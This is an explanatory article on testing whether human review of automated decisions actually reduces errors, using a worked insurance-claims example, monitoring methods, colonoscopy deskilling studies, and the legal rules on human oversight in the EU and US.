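A test on 1,000 claims is too small to show whether the review in the first comparison adds or removes errors overall. The handler removed 30 errors and added 38, a net increase of 8. The standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of 30 + 38, or 8.2. The 95% margin is therefore about 16, which gives a range from 8 fewer errors to 24 more. The insurer would need about 4,100 claims to show that a review with these rates adds errors.

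The second comparison needs a tolerance, because no test can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. The insurer might decide to accept up to 5 more errors per 1,000 claims than unaided handlers make. The review step passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference is below 5.

### Redesigning the queue

A review step can pass both comparisons and still waste a lot of time. Suppose the insurer ranks its 1,000 claims by risk and sends the handler only the top 200, which hold 40 of the 50 errors. Errors are then four times as common in her queue. Assume this raises her catch rate to 75% and her wrongful change rate falls to 3%.

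The reviewer catches 30 errors, misses 10 and introduces errors into about 5 of the 160 correct claims. Another 10 errors never reach her. The insurer ends up with about 25 wrong claims instead of 58, while doing a fifth as many reviews.

The handler catches the same number of errors as before. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 800 claims she no longer reviews, because she used to introduce errors into about 32 of them.

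| | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Correct claims spoiled | Total errors | Harm if an escaped error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Review all 1,000 claims | 30 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| Review 200, which hold 40 errors | 30 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 205 |
| Same 200, but her rates stay at 60% and 4% | 24 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 266 |
| Review 200, which hold only 25 errors | 19 | 31 | 5 | about 36 | 318 |

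If the ranking finds only half of the errors, the total rises from 25 to about 36, which is still lower than with no review or with a review of everything. But 31 errors escape instead of 20, so if escaped errors are ten times as harmful, the insurer would do better to review all 1,000 claims.

The insurer can work out how good the ranking has to be. If the 200 claims hold r errors, then 50 − 0.75r errors escape and the handler spoils 0.03(200 − r) correct claims. The harm is

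10(50 − 0.75r) + 0.03(200 − r) = 506 − 7.53r

This is below 238 only if r is at least 36, so the ranking has to place at least 36 of the 50 errors among the items she reviews.

The insurer should assess the extra reviews separately when deciding whether they are worth the time. At 5 minutes per claim, reviewing the 200 riskiest claims takes about 17 hours, or 33 minutes for each error caught. Reviewing the other 800 would take another 67 hours. At her old rates, the reviewer would catch 6 of their 10 errors but spoil about 32 correct claims, so the total number of errors would rise. If a missed error counts as ten times as harmful as a spoiled claim, those 67 hours prevent a net 28 units of harm. They are therefore worthwhile only if a spoiled claim costs the insurer more than about two hours of her pay.

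### What to monitor

These rates can change after the insurer has approved the design. The ranking could get worse without the handler noticing, because she never sees the claims it leaves out. About 1.3% of those 800 claims are wrong if the ranking works as planned, and 3.1% if it finds only half of the errors. A random check of 200 unreviewed claims would find two or three errors in the first case and about six in the second, so the insurer would have to combine several weeks of checks to distinguish the two.

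For the claims the handler does review, the insurer should track the machine error rate in a random sample, her catch rate on seeded errors, her override rate and her time per claim. No single one of these shows what has gone wrong, but together they often do. The figures below are made up, and start from the handler who reviewed every claim:

| | Machine error rate | Seeded catch rate | Override rate | Time per claim |
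|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 5% | 60% | 6.8% | 5 minutes |
| Rubber-stamping | 5% | 20% | 2% | 1 minute |
| Worse machine | 10% | 60% | 9.6% | 5 minutes |
| Tired team | 5% | 60% early in the shift, 40% late | 6.8% early, 5.8% late | Often changes during the shift |

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without really checking them. Reviewers catch fewer errors, override the machine less often and spend less time on each review, even though the machine has not improved. When the machine gets worse, a good reviewer overrides it more often and still catches the same share of seeded errors. A tired team does worse late in the shift or on busy days and recovers after rest, so the insurer has to record when each review took place to spot this pattern.

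A manager who watches only the override rate can also miss a decline in both the machine and the handler. If the machine error rate doubles to 10% while the handler's catch rate falls to 32%, her override rate is still 6.8%, but escaped errors rise from 20 to 68 per 1,000 claims.

The insurer should track her catch rate for each type of error, since an average of 60% can hide a much lower rate for wrong payees. A software update may introduce a kind of error that the seeds don't include, so the insurer should regularly add new errors from its random sample to the seeds.

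One bad week is weak evidence that the handler is catching fewer errors than she used to. With 20 seeded errors a week and a true catch rate of 60%, she will catch 12 on average, but anywhere from 8 to 16 is normal chance variation. The insurer can detect a lasting drop sooner by keeping a running total, a method called cumulative summation, than by waiting for one terrible week. Each week, it takes the shortfall below 12, subtracts 2 and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. It investigates when the total reaches 8, which usually takes about five weeks if her catch rate drops to 40%. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about AI in colonoscopy, describes a study that used this method to follow doctors' performance over three years.

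Somebody other than the reviewer should watch these figures. A person who judges one case at a time can easily miss a gradual change, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and software developers may be better placed to notice it, because they can track shifts across many patients without also having to treat them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from correcting single outputs in real time. The people who do it need the power to withdraw a software update or shrink the queue, so that they can act on a problem as well as document it.

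### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers may slowly get worse at the underlying task if the machine does most of it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unaided performance in the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

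Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

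The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the centres' colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

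The patients also differed. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men had more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for several such differences and still found a decline, though they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

Another reason for caution is that detection was also below the original 28.4% when doctors used the AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, although the gap could be due to chance. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill more directly explains the drop without it.

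Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
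|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance after AI differed reliably from its performance before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 points, so the Norwegian result doesn't firmly contradict the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much, and would then have had little reason to lose skill.

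The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out small polyps, so it could miss a decline in finding those.

The three-year study in the editorial, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the AI arrived, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial says that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors, which is odd because that study included only experienced ones.)

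The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but an organisation still has reason to take the risk seriously. Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating in a reply published with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may just shift their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as they can still manage when the AI fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

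A loss of skill would also distort the acceptance test, because a review step can more easily match unaided people if they have got worse. In the Polish study, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 compared with the months before it arrived. An organisation should measure the unaided baseline before installing the machine and keep that figure for later tests.

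### What the law requires

Several laws require human review, but they mostly specify who reviews and what powers that person has, rather than how many errors the review must catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

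Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties. According to *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), hospitals must, among other things, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking such rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The paper cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

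The EU has postponed these duties since Dennstädt and colleagues gave their start date as August 2026. The duties now begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but Article 14 does not require anyone to state how accurate the reviewer is. A hospital could appoint trained people, give them a stop button, warn them about automation bias and never learn whether they catch 20% or 80% of the errors.

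Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for some contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

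The quality of review matters legally because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If token approval counted as human involvement, any company could avoid the rule by having someone click a button. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Neither the law nor the court set a minimum catch rate for human involvement to count as meaningful.

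In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains what developers should show doctors to meet this condition. It doesn't require developers seeking the exemption to test whether doctors who see that information reject wrong advice. In the earlier experiment with hospital clinicians, image explanations did little to help them reject wrong advice.

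Some US states regulate how health insurers review denials. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on another source's recommendation. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, and an insurer that did the same would find it hard to argue that it had met these requirements. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrongful denials their directors catch.

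Duke Health's *Comment* describes a proposal that requires more than a signature, with four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. An inspector could check all four fairly easily. These conditions are necessary but may not be enough. The students in the prescribing experiment had the reference material and the power to override the alerts, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

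### Whether to rely on human review at all

Critics argue that these rules ask people to do something they are bad at. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He thinks such policies can do harm by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make a similar argument about medicine in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*.

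Toro-Tobon et al. (2026) object in *Clinician in the loop* that review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a doctor thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI was right.

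If doctors face paperwork and possible blame only when they override the system, a sensible doctor will demand more evidence before overriding it. Making reviewers accountable therefore doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

Supporters of human review have reasons that don't depend on average accuracy. People affected by a decision may want someone to answer for it, and a chance to explain facts that the software never received. Ghanem doesn't support human review of everything, and accepts that other programs can find many software faults. He would still have people decide what the software is supposed to do, be accountable for it and stop it as a last resort.

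Unusual cases are another good reason. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are so unusual that the software gets 5 of them wrong, and the handler corrects 4 of those. That is excellent work, but it wouldn't show in the overall result if she also introduced errors into 38 ordinary claims.

None of these benefits requires a person to check every output. The insurer can send unusual claims to a handler and pay most ordinary ones automatically. It can also let any customer appeal a decision to someone with the time and authority to change it. Appeals also bring new evidence, but they can't replace random checks, because many people never appeal.

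The critics' case is strongest when an organisation uses human review as proof of safety without testing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Green would require government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, then submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. An insurer could apply the evidence requirement to itself. If its review step fails the accuracy tests, it may still have good reasons to keep a person involved, but it should approve the software only if the error rate would be acceptable without the reviewer.
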